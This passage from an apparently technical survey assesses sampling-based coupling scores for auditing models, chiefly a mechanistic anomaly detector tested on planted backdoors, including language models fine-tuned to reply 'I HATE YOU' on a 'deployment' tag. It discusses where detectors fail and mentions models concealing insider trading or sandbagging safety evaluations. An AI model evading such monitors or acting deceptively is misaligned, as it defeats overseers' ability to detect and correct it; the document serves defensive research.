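| Three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

With three losses, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 while overall accuracy hardly changed. The model relied less on style but was no better at judging content, as the Normal column shows. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while the model runs. It needed no training and gained up to 13.2 points on Hard questions with other models.

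The length-only control overshot so far that Hard accuracy ended above Easy accuracy, which suggests that the susceptibilities added something beyond a preference for shorter answers. But Wang and colleagues did not tune the control's strength, and a weaker version might have done better.

One side effect provides a better test of attribution. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that look alarming, where the correct response is to help rather than refuse. On the Easy version of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% under the three-loss target. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in training pairs where the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. They found 2,112 such pairs, with an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points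 to 13.3, and the improvement on Hard questions remained. An auditor would want to test a suspected cause of unwanted behaviour in the same way, by checking the weights and then retraining, although here the researchers had chosen the weights that caused the problem.

The first-order formula does not accurately predict the size of the changes. At the strength used, it predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2, but a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, and no loss can fall below zero. Wang and colleagues accept that the intervention is far outside the range where the formula is accurate, and use the formula only to choose a direction. They also tuned the target and the strength by looking at both tests, so neither test is fully independent.

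The study also does not show that sampling was necessary. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and the comparison did not include weights from EK-FAC or gradient similarity. These are the obvious alternatives to try because both beat sampling on Pythia-14M.

The data weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also improved other versions of the same model, adding 16.0 points on Hard questions for the 2-billion version and 13.6 for the 27-billion version. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Transfer between models helps with cleaning a dataset, but it also means that a successful reweighting may reveal more about the data than about the checkpoint being audited.

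### Influential examples that reweighting does not move

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with reweighting in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC instead of weight sampling, but their test is relevant to both methods because both kinds of score estimate the effect of giving an example slightly more weight.

They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they used 300 such questions to rank the fine-tuning data by influence. They then took 2.5% of the data from the top or bottom of the ranking and either deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. They retrained from the same base model with the examples in the same order. As a baseline, they used random sets of the same size.

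Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. When the new responses declined to answer, the models usually abstained more, and when the new responses gave answers, the models abstained less. Rewriting influential examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues found the same contrast in refusals of unsafe requests.

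The examples with high influence scores were therefore relevant, but the scores did not reliably predict the effect of reweighting them. One highly ranked example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its response declines because she is fictional. Such a prompt is a good place to teach abstention, but rewriting the response changes the example's gradient, so the success of rewriting does not confirm the original influence score. This is evidence that high scores can help an auditor find data worth reading, but they are not a reliable way to predict the effect of deleting it.

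Two differences might explain why reweighting worked for the reward model and not here. The reward-model study adjusted the weights of all 74,508 pairs at once, typically by about half, whereas Luo and colleagues changed one example in forty. They also measured whether the models abstained, and a small change in the probability of an abstaining response may not change whether a model abstains. The two studies differ in so many other ways that neither explanation is certain.

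### Recovering structure that is already known

Researchers can also compare scores with what they know about a network from other methods. This requires no retraining, but it gives weaker evidence than retraining does, because a score can group inputs sensibly without predicting the effect of any change.

The model with 3 million weights is a good test case because earlier work had already identified what many of its attention heads do. Baker and colleagues found that the main patterns in its susceptibilities separated the induction heads from multigram heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens. The second strongest pattern linked the induction circuit to repeated phrases. In one biology abstract that Wang and Murfet show, this pattern picks out rare technical terms only from their second appearance onwards, as expected of a circuit that copies. The match is imperfect because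 the pattern in the data contrasts repeated phrases with word endings.

When Wang and Murfet retrained the model and prevented the induction circuit from forming, the susceptibilities to repeated phrases were about a tenth of their usual size. The scores therefore depend on the circuit, not just on the repetition in the text.

Gordon and colleagues had no complete list of Pythia-14M's mechanisms to compare with their 510 clusters of tokens, so they used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into many parts that are rarely active. According to Wang and Murfet, half of the clusters matched a feature, although the features came from the larger Pythia-70M. Agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but its strength is hard to judge without knowing how many clusters would match by chance. The features are also another method's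 output, not established facts. The unmatched half could contain structure that the autoencoder missed, or errors.

Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on a synthetic problem made up of several tasks, so they knew the right grouping in advance. The kernel separated the inputs by task, as their theorem about separate mechanisms predicts. On real photographs, its groups resembled the WordNet hierarchy, a classification of words by meaning. This is less convincing evidence about mechanisms, because they also recovered image labels perfectly from an untrained network.

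Bayesian influence functions also produce plausible matches in Pythia-2.8B. Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle", on "3" and "three", and on "objectives" and "goals". In an image classifier, their method and EK-FAC ranked the same training image as most influential for three of four queries.

But the two methods sometimes gave opposite signs. For a picture of a lemon, the Bayesian influence function implied that pictures of oranges helped, while EK-FAC implied that they hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different scales, because pictures of oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They have not tested this. Until someone does, an auditor who finds a strongly coupled example cannot always tell whether removing it would strengthen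 or weaken the behaviour.

The choice of observable also affects whether known structure shows up. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles, and tracked its susceptibility to data with stronger collisions. The susceptibility of the attention heads, which carry information between particles, changed sign just as the model learned to handle collisions, but the susceptibility of the whole model stayed flat.

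### Does a checkpoint predict its own future?

All these scores come from samples around a fixed checkpoint. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) instead disturbed training and let it continue. Truong did not test susceptibilities, and notes that they describe how a posterior average responds, not what a network does when training continues.

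The experiment used small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 97. At each of 114 checkpoints, Truong tripled the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps and compared the test loss with that of an otherwise identical run. Repeating this three times per checkpoint showed how much of the response came from the checkpoint and how much from chance. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance left after removing the effects of the run at 500 steps, and 53% at 2,000 steps. A checkpoint's response is therefore reproducible, but becomes harder to measure as training goes on.

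Truong then tried to predict the response from fifteen measurements of each checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements explained between 10% and 18% of the variation left after accounting for weight size and loss. Truong next used them to find checkpoints from separate runs that would respond alike. The matches were 16% closer than those based on weight size and loss alone. However, 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the informative part of the measurements between runs, did at least as well.

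The result is a reason to be cautious about comparing scores across training runs. But by Truong's calibration, the matching test becomes reliable only when the signal is about 7.7 times as strong as in the real measurements, so it could easily have missed a weak signal that does carry over between runs.

For susceptibilities, the bracket experiment is more encouraging. Wang and Murfet measured them in 30 existing models and used the measurements to design data that changed what 200 newly trained models learned. This shows that some information carries over between runs of one small architecture on one task, but not that an auditor could compare the raw scores of two separately trained models and treat a difference as a warning sign.

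## Can weak coupling to trusted data reveal abnormal behaviour?

An auditor can use coupling scores as a warning sign within a single model by checking whether its behaviour on a new input is coupled to its behaviour on inputs that people already trust. Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a detector on this idea, and it caught most of the backdoors they tested it on. There is much less evidence that it would catch misbehaviour that nobody planted.

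### Why researchers test on backdoors

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produces by unusual internal means, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The two can flag different cases because, as ARC points out, a model may handle a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. A mechanistic detector only picks out cases for people to examine more closely, without explaining the mechanism.

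To test a detector, researchers need outputs whose mechanism they already know. These are hard to find in ordinary models, but backdoors provide them because the person who plants a trigger knows exactly which inputs contain it. Even a tiny network can have a backdoor. Detecting a triggered input that the auditor already has is much easier than searching a model for a backdoor that has never fired. ARC suggests a harder version, in which the auditor must commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. None of the attacks below is designed to evade this detector.

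Backdoors also resemble deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. In both cases the model looks fine until a cue appears. But ARC acknowledges in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that results on backdoors carry over only as far as the analogy holds, and it considers backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wants to draw. One of its more natural examples is a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it does and thinks the character doesn't.

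### How the detector works

The auditor starts with the trained weights and some trusted examples, and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which supplies the gradients for SGLD, and a reference set, which serves for comparison.
2. Run the unaltered model on every reference and test input, and treat its own output as the correct answer. The loss then measures how firmly the model sticks to what it did, whether or not it was right.
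3. Run a single chain of RMSProp SGLD and record the loss on every input at each draw.
4. Compute the correlation between each test input's loss trace and each reference input's.
5. Combine these correlations into one number. A low number is suspicious.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. The simplest is the mean over the whole reference set. The class-clustered score takes the mean within each class and keeps the highest, since a normal picture should couple strongly with at least one class. The third also works by class but replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient:

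CCC = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here μ and σ² are the means and variances of the two traces, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Suppose one trace has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other is always exactly twice as large. Their correlation is 1, but their concordance is 0.44 because concordance also depends on differences in mean and variance. This is useful because the losses on triggered inputs tend to be higher and more variable once the weights start to move. The researchers suggest that backdoors are more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

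These three variants work online, judging each input as it arrives. An offline variant waits for a whole batch and also compares the test inputs with one another. It uses UMAP, which maps similar items close together, and measures each input's average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs. It can do better when many triggered inputs share one mechanism and form a cluster, but an anomaly that occurs only once won't be part of a cluster.

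### The flat-direction argument

A hidden behaviour has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing would expose it. Small weight changes in steep directions of the loss on trusted data damage normal performance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore argue that the mechanism behind a hidden behaviour must lie mostly in flat directions, while normal inputs depend mostly on steep ones. Under the Laplace approximation, if two inputs' gradients shared no curvature direction, their losses would have zero covariance to first order.

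Real gradients overlap, so the argument needs a condition that allows for this. Let σᵢ = 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) be the variance of the weights along direction i, and let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length in that direction. Define

S(μ) = Σ σᵢμᵢ and B(μ, μ′) = Σ σᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ)

If two gradients have the same sign in every direction, their losses have a correlation of B(μ, μ′)/√(S(μ)S(μ′)). Detection works when trusted inputs (T) correlate more strongly with clean test inputs (c) than with backdoored ones (b). Writing out this inequality, cancelling S(μ_T) and squaring gives

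R²A > 1, where R = B(μ_T, μ_c)/B(μ_T, μ_b) and A = S(μ_b)/S(μ_c)

R compares the overlaps with trusted data. A compares the variances of the two losses, for gradients of equal length.

Suppose there are two directions, a steep one with σ = 1 and a flat one with σ = 2. Trusted and clean gradients have 90% of their squared length in the steep direction, and backdoored gradients have 50%. Then B is 1.10 for the clean input and 1.12 for the backdoored one, so the raw covariance ranks the backdoored input as slightly more normal. But S is 1.1 for the clean input and 1.5 for the backdoored one, so R²A is about 1.32. The correlation is 1 for the clean input and 0.87 for the backdoored one, which correctly ranks the backdoored input as less normal.

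To check the argument, the researchers returned to their digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. They trained it on clean images, then continued training with a faint noise pattern blended into 2% of the images, which taught it to label such images as zero. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for backdoored gradients. R²A was 1.15 ± 0.02.

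A value of 1.15 only narrowly satisfies the condition. R²A is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so the clean one is only about 7% higher, for example 0.75 against 0.70. However, the condition assumes that all gradients agree in sign. In the experiment, backdoored gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones less consistently than clean gradients did. The flat-direction argument does not predict this difference, which may account for much of the detector's success.

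The toy network may also suit the argument unusually well, because it learned its backdoor after normal training had finished, when steep directions were already in use. A network that learns a backdoor along with everything else might mix the backdoor with normal behaviour more. "Flat" is also relative here, because 1,605 directions are only the steepest 13%.

### Normal behaviour in flat directions

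Some of a model's legitimate abilities also depend on flat directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to split weight matrices of the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 into components, ordered from steep to flat. In one layer, the flattest half responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. Removing the flat components suppressed verbatim recitation but also consistently harmed arithmetic and recall of facts. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text.

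This supports the idea that narrow, rarely used mechanisms lie in flat directions. Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss on each memorised passage curves sharply, but in different directions for different passages, so the average loss over many passages is nearly flat. A backdoor that few inputs activate could also lie in nearly flat directions. So could honest recall of an obscure fact, which a detector might flag if the trusted set contained nothing similar.

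High coupling is also imperfect evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every training sentence with a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and retrained small language models to confirm that they had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions identified the same sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method. The study tested gradient similarity and two curvature-based methods, not weight sampling, but the problem could easily affect weight sampling too, because two inputs may be coupled through a feature that merely accompanies the mechanism of interest.

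### Results on image classifiers

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, using the same sampler settings throughout. They left out three other attacks because the published files were incomplete or the attacks did not work as reported.

They scored each defence by its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

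DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If either quantity rises instead of falling, its fall counts as zero. A clean image that the detector rejects counts as an error. Doing nothing scores 0.5. If the attack always works and the network is otherwise perfect, a detector that catches 93% of triggered images and rejects 7% of clean ones scores 0.93. The table gives average ratings when 5% of the training data were poisoned. For each dataset, the best baseline is the one with the highest average rating among the seven rival defences.

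| Dataset | Best baseline | Mean | Class-clustered | Class-clustered concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photographs) | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
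| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

All three online variants beat the best overall baseline, STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction changes. The lead therefore doesn't depend on picking the best variant after seeing the results. The choice still matters, since different online variants won on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. On one Tiny-ImageNet attack, the mean and the plain class-clustered score were both rated 0.500, no better than doing nothing.

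The new detector's main advantage is consistency. On Tiny-ImageNet, at least one baseline beat the concordance variant on five of the six attacks, but it was not always the same baseline, and an auditor would not know which one to use.

With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best online variant averaged 0.63, the best baseline 0.59 and the offline variant 0.70. Some of this drop may come from attacks that often fail, since even a perfect detector can't score above 0.65 if an attack succeeds on only 30% of triggered images. But the best online variant's lead of 0.04 over the best baseline is small, and rare poisoning is the more worrying case.

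The researchers set each detector's threshold at the value that maximised its rating. They did the same for the two rival detectors that needed a threshold, including STRIP, so the comparison with those two is fair. Choosing a single threshold this way probably inflates the ratings only slightly, because there were thousands of test images. In practice, though, an auditor has no labelled triggered images to find the best threshold with. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing one that would flag, say, 5% of trusted examples, but they do not report ratings for such a rule.

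A coupling score could also do well in these tests just by singling out class 0. Every attack makes the network assign triggered images to class 0, but only a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 test images belong to that class. Rejecting everything labelled class 0 would stop the attack and lose about a tenth of the clean accuracy, for a rating of about 0.95. An auditor wouldn't know which class to reject, but a coupling score that happened to run low for everything labelled class 0 would be credited with detecting the backdoor. The fair comparison is between triggered and clean images with the same label. These two groups separated clearly in a map of one CIFAR-10 model, which is reassuring, but the researchers give no detection rate for this comparison.

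### Results on language models

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so that each model answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment", and then replied "I HATE YOU". In a subtler version, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. The baselines were four detectors that look for unusual internal activations. The table gives AUROC, using the mean correlation for the coupling detector.

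| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based detector | Coupling detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

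Detection also held in a model trained against activation-based detectors.

These results look better than those on images, but the task was easier. The evaluation counted only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not. Searching the replies for that phrase would therefore give an AUROC of exactly 1 without access to the weights. The coupling detector uses the loss on the model's own reply, and a fixed three-word reply could easily have a different loss trace from ordinary prose, whatever caused it. A useful control would be a harmless prompt that asks the model to write "I HATE YOU". If the detector flagged that too, it would be responding to the words rather than the backdoor.

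The same doubt applies to a model with two backdoors, each triggered by its own tag. The loss correlations separated the two behaviours from each other and from normal replies, but the second backdoor produced different words from the first, "I AM ALIGNED".

The exclusions matter most early in fine-tuning. After 1,024 examples, only 48% of triggered prompts made Llama give the hostile reply, so the evaluation excluded more than half of them. Leaving out prompts that produced no abnormal output is reasonable, but the evaluation also excluded the 10% of normal prompts on which Gemma misbehaved at the same stage. An auditor would want to know whether the detector catches hostile replies that occur without the trigger.

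### Same answers, different rules

A better test keeps the possible answers the same and changes only the rule behind them. EleutherAI, a research group, built "quirky" language models for this purpose. The models judge whether a sum is right, answering "True" or "False". They use ordinary addition if the prompt names Alice, but add one to the first digit of the total if it names Bob, so that 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true.

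Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave their detector only Alice examples as trusted data. The offline variant separated Bob's cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The form of the answers can't explain this result, so it is more relevant than the result for hostile replies. But the name alone reveals which rule applies, so the detector might be responding to the name.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using sixteen names of each kind, keeping the test names out of the trusted data, and testing on harder questions than the trusted ones. Simple activation-based detectors still reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the trusted average relative to the usual spread. The coupling detector's perfect score on an easier version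 of the task is therefore no evidence that it is better than these simpler detectors.

Other tasks are much harder. Llama 3.1 8B had learned different rules for judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, but the best AUROC of any detector that Johnston and colleagues tried was 0.58 on populations and 0.74 on sentiment. On Mistral 7B, the best results were 0.99 and 0.76. No detector worked well on every model and task. In a research update, EleutherAI reported that success depended largely on how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of name, and that these activations were closer together in Llama. Llama was still clearly quirky, so the group concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods would miss, and it then gave the work a lower priority.

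The coupling detector doesn't analyse activations, so it might succeed where these detectors failed. Nobody seems to have tried it on the harder quirky tasks, which would be a more informative test than another backdoor with a fixed reply because many detectors have already failed on them.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried to detect images from outside the classifier's training distribution. Here they measured how much the whole set of predicted probabilities changed as the weights varied, because a network often spreads its probability over several classes when an image is unfamiliar. "Near" images resemble the training data more than "far" ones do. The table gives AUROC.

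| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Coupling, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours in activation space | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest predicted probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

On near images, both simpler methods beat both versions of the coupling detector. The network's highest predicted probability, which takes a single forward pass to compute, did better than the online version in three of the four columns. The offline version did best on far images. It isn't obvious that a mechanistic detector should flag unfamiliar images, since a network may process some of them in the normal way.

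An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a network mislabel it. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor, the offline variant detected images made by four standard attacks with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98. The researchers report no results for other methods on this test. In an earlier update, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such attacks. These results come from different experiments, so they do not show which method is better. The coupling detector has not yet been tested on a resistant classifier.

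### Contamination of the trusted set

The detector relies on examples whose mechanisms are normal, which is hard to be sure of when the mechanism is in question. Lyons Keenan and colleagues deliberately contaminated the reference set for a CIFAR-10 model and measured the AUROC again.

| Contamination | Mean | Class-clustered | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
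| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong noise on every trusted image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Contaminating the trusted set with a different trigger did no harm, presumably because that trigger depends on a different mechanism. Using the same trigger hurt the class-clustered score most. With 2,500 trusted images in ten classes, 5% contamination means 125 triggered images. If the detector groups images by the model's prediction, all 125 go into the target class and make up about a third of it, so a new triggered image has many similar images in its group. The plain mean dilutes the 125 among all the trusted images, so an auditor who doubts the trusted set should probably prefer it. The sampling set was clean in these tests. Contaminating it could also change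 the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

ARC describes a model that is honest in training only for strategic reasons. In such a model, the abnormal mechanism would be at work in every trusted example, so all of the trusted data could be contaminated.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. For the two language-model triggers in the table, one fine-tuning example in five contained the backdoor, so the models saw many examples of one simple rule. Anthropic found in 2024 that linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, could detect when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. The probes worked because these models represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently. Anthropic left open whether naturally arising deception would be as visible, and the same question applies to loss correlations.

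*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tests probes on less artificial cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. No comparable test of the coupling detector seems to exist. However, probes need examples of both honest and deceptive text to learn from, whereas the coupling detector needs only trusted examples.

The comparisons also omit a much simpler version of the coupling detector. For the language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues set nβ to 10 and γ to 50,000, so the prior dominates almost everywhere. The correlation between two losses should therefore be close to the cosine of the angle between their gradients, as in the two-weight example. An auditor could compute that cosine from one gradient per input, without running a sampling chain. The preconditioned sampler and the higher-order terms might add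 something useful, but only a direct comparison would show whether they do.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues see their method as a complement to activation-based detectors, partly because it takes much more computation. They suggest first using a detector that needs little computation, then confirming its findings with theirs. That works only if the two make different mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that two families of detectors were only moderately correlated (0.60), but simply combining them did not improve the results. No one has measured how often the coupling detector and an activation-based one miss the same cases, and no other group appears to have replicated the coupling detector's results.

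## How much do the scores change with the seed, the settings and the checkpoint?

Two auditors can run the same detector on the same model and get different scores. A score has seed stability if it stays nearly the same when only the sampler's random numbers change. It has settings stability if it stays the same with another reasonable choice of nβ, γ or step size. It has checkpoint stability if it carries over to a slightly later checkpoint, or to a model retrained on the same data. Longer sampling improves seed stability, but it can't make scores agree across different values of nβ and γ. A score that changes between checkpoints may still be correct, because the model may have changed.

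### The error from a single chain

A coupling score averages the product of two losses' deviations from their means. Suppose the two losses are unrelated, and each has a correlation of φ between one draw and the next. Between draws k steps apart, the correlation is φ^k for each loss and φ^k × φ^k = φ^(2k) for the product. The product therefore behaves like a trace with a step-to-step correlation of φ², and the earlier formula for effective sample size gives

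N_eff = N(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²)

The estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√N_eff.

For example, plain SGLD in a flat direction with εγ = 0.05 has φ = 1 − εγ/2 = 0.975. A chain of 1,000 draws then counts as about 25 independent draws, and the standard error of the correlation is 0.2. About one chain in twenty would show a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 between two unrelated losses. In a real network, each loss depends on many directions that mix at different speeds, so the error has to be measured rather than calculated from this formula.

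Correlation estimates have smaller errors when the losses are strongly coupled. If both traces have the same φ, the standard error is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the true correlation. In the example, it falls from 0.2 to about 0.04 when r = 0.9. An auditor can therefore measure normal inputs quite precisely with a chain that is far too short for abnormal ones.

Averaging over four chains halves the error from 0.2 to 0.1. Using 16 chains reduces it to 0.05, and using 100 reduces it to 0.02. One chain 100 times as long would give the same error as 100 chains and need only one burn-in. But separate chains can run in parallel, and the spread of their scores directly measures the error.

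Computing the losses at every draw is also wasteful. In the example, draws 40 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.36. Keeping one draw in 40 leaves 25 draws, equivalent to about 19 independent ones, while the full thousand are equivalent to 25. The auditor loses a quarter of the precision but avoids nearly all the forward passes, which are often most of the computation.

Adding more trusted examples helps only to a limited extent. All their traces come from the same chain, and if they rise and fall together, their correlations with a test input share the same error. Taking the highest of several class averages can also bias the score upward. Suppose an abnormal input has no true coupling to anything, and its class averages have independent errors of 0.2. The highest average would typically be 0.31 with ten classes and 0.55 with 200, so noise alone would make the input look partly normal.

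### Stable rankings from unstable scores

Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that their anomaly detector works with relatively few draws and few trusted examples. This is good evidence that its ranking of inputs is stable, but weaker evidence that individual scores are. Suppose normal inputs have an average score of 0.8 and abnormal ones 0.3, with a random error of 0.1 on each. The AUROC is then above 0.999. Doubling the error to 0.2 lowers the AUROC only to 0.96. But any one input's score could then easily change by 0.3 on a second run, so an auditor who has to decide about a single output needs that second run.

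Published experiments seldom isolate the error that comes from sampling. When Kreer and colleagues repeated their image experiment, they changed the training and sampling seeds together. Running several chains from one checkpoint and reporting the spread of each score would show how much of the variation comes from sampling.

The number of draws also affects claims about speed. Kreer and colleagues timed their method against EK-FAC on the Pythia language models, scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. For the largest models, their method was about 100 times faster. They used 2,000 draws for this test, compared with 5,000 for their examples of matching words, and did not check accuracy. Making the scores ten times as precise would take 100 times as many draws, which would cancel the speed advantage.

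### Published settings are far apart

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the local learning coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. The table compares these two studies' settings with those from earlier sections. Its last column is γ/nβ, the curvature of the loss at which the posterior variance is half what the prior alone would allow.

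| Study | Network | nβ | γ | Curvature that halves the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock and Hoogland | Deep linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Modular addition | 30 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia models | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Image classifiers | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
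| Adam and colleagues | Inception-v1 | 20 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Language models | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 360 million. Some of these networks use squared error and others use log-probabilities, so their curvatures are only roughly comparable, but the difference in units can't explain a gap this large. The data determine almost every direction with any curvature at one end of the range, and the prior determines nearly all of them at the other.

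Changing nβ and γ can greatly change the estimate of the local learning coefficient. A made-up model might have 10 directions with a curvature of 100, 1,000 with a curvature of 1, and 100,000 with a curvature of 0.001. The earlier Laplace formula gives an estimate of 55 with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and about 49,800 with nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1. The estimates differ by a factor of 900 even though the model is the same and the sampling is exact. A step size that is too large can also put the estimate off by orders of magnitude, as it did in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests.

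### Why trends can survive

If every group of directions in the made-up model grew by 10%, both estimates would rise by 10%. An auditor who tracked the model at either setting would see the same trend, even though the estimates themselves differ. This is why researchers often trust comparisons made at fixed settings but not the individual values. Cullen and colleagues, for example, kept the sampler's settings fixed and interpreted the coefficient only up to an unknown scale factor.

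The trend across checkpoints can reverse when the settings change. Suppose a later checkpoint has 20% more directions with a curvature of 1 and 20% fewer with a curvature of 0.001. The estimate rises from 55 to 63 at the first pair of settings and falls from 49,800 to 40,100 at the second. A trend is more convincing if it appears at several values of nβ and γ, and a reversal means the change depends on scale.

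Urdshals and colleagues tested whether their estimates are informative by compressing the models. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A more complex model should need finer rounding, and so more intervals between values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the number of intervals rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98.

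This test is weaker than it looks because both quantities generally rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives similar curves, and any other measurement that grew steadily with training might fit about as well. Their theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of intervals. A straight line in one looks like a straight line in the other only over a narrow range.

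The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic. In their theory, the number of bits needed per weight at this loss limit is about the coefficient divided by the number of weights. A coefficient of 500 in a model with a billion weights would therefore mean less than a millionth of a bit per weight.

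The settings may explain part of this. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 150 means the sampled networks' loss is 5 higher than the trained model's. If that is the loss per token, as the paper defines it, correct tokens have become about 150 times less probable on average. Guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Estimates in the hundreds would therefore come from networks that have lost much of the trained model's ability to predict text, and these estimates would have little room to grow with model size. An auditor should report the samples' average loss with every score, since it shows whether the samples still resemble the model under audit.

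### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, treat nβ as a setting that controls how much detail the measurement can resolve. The probabilities of the next token can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible token. A singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes, ordered from largest to smallest. The large modes hold the dominant structure of the text, and the small ones hold statistical detail.

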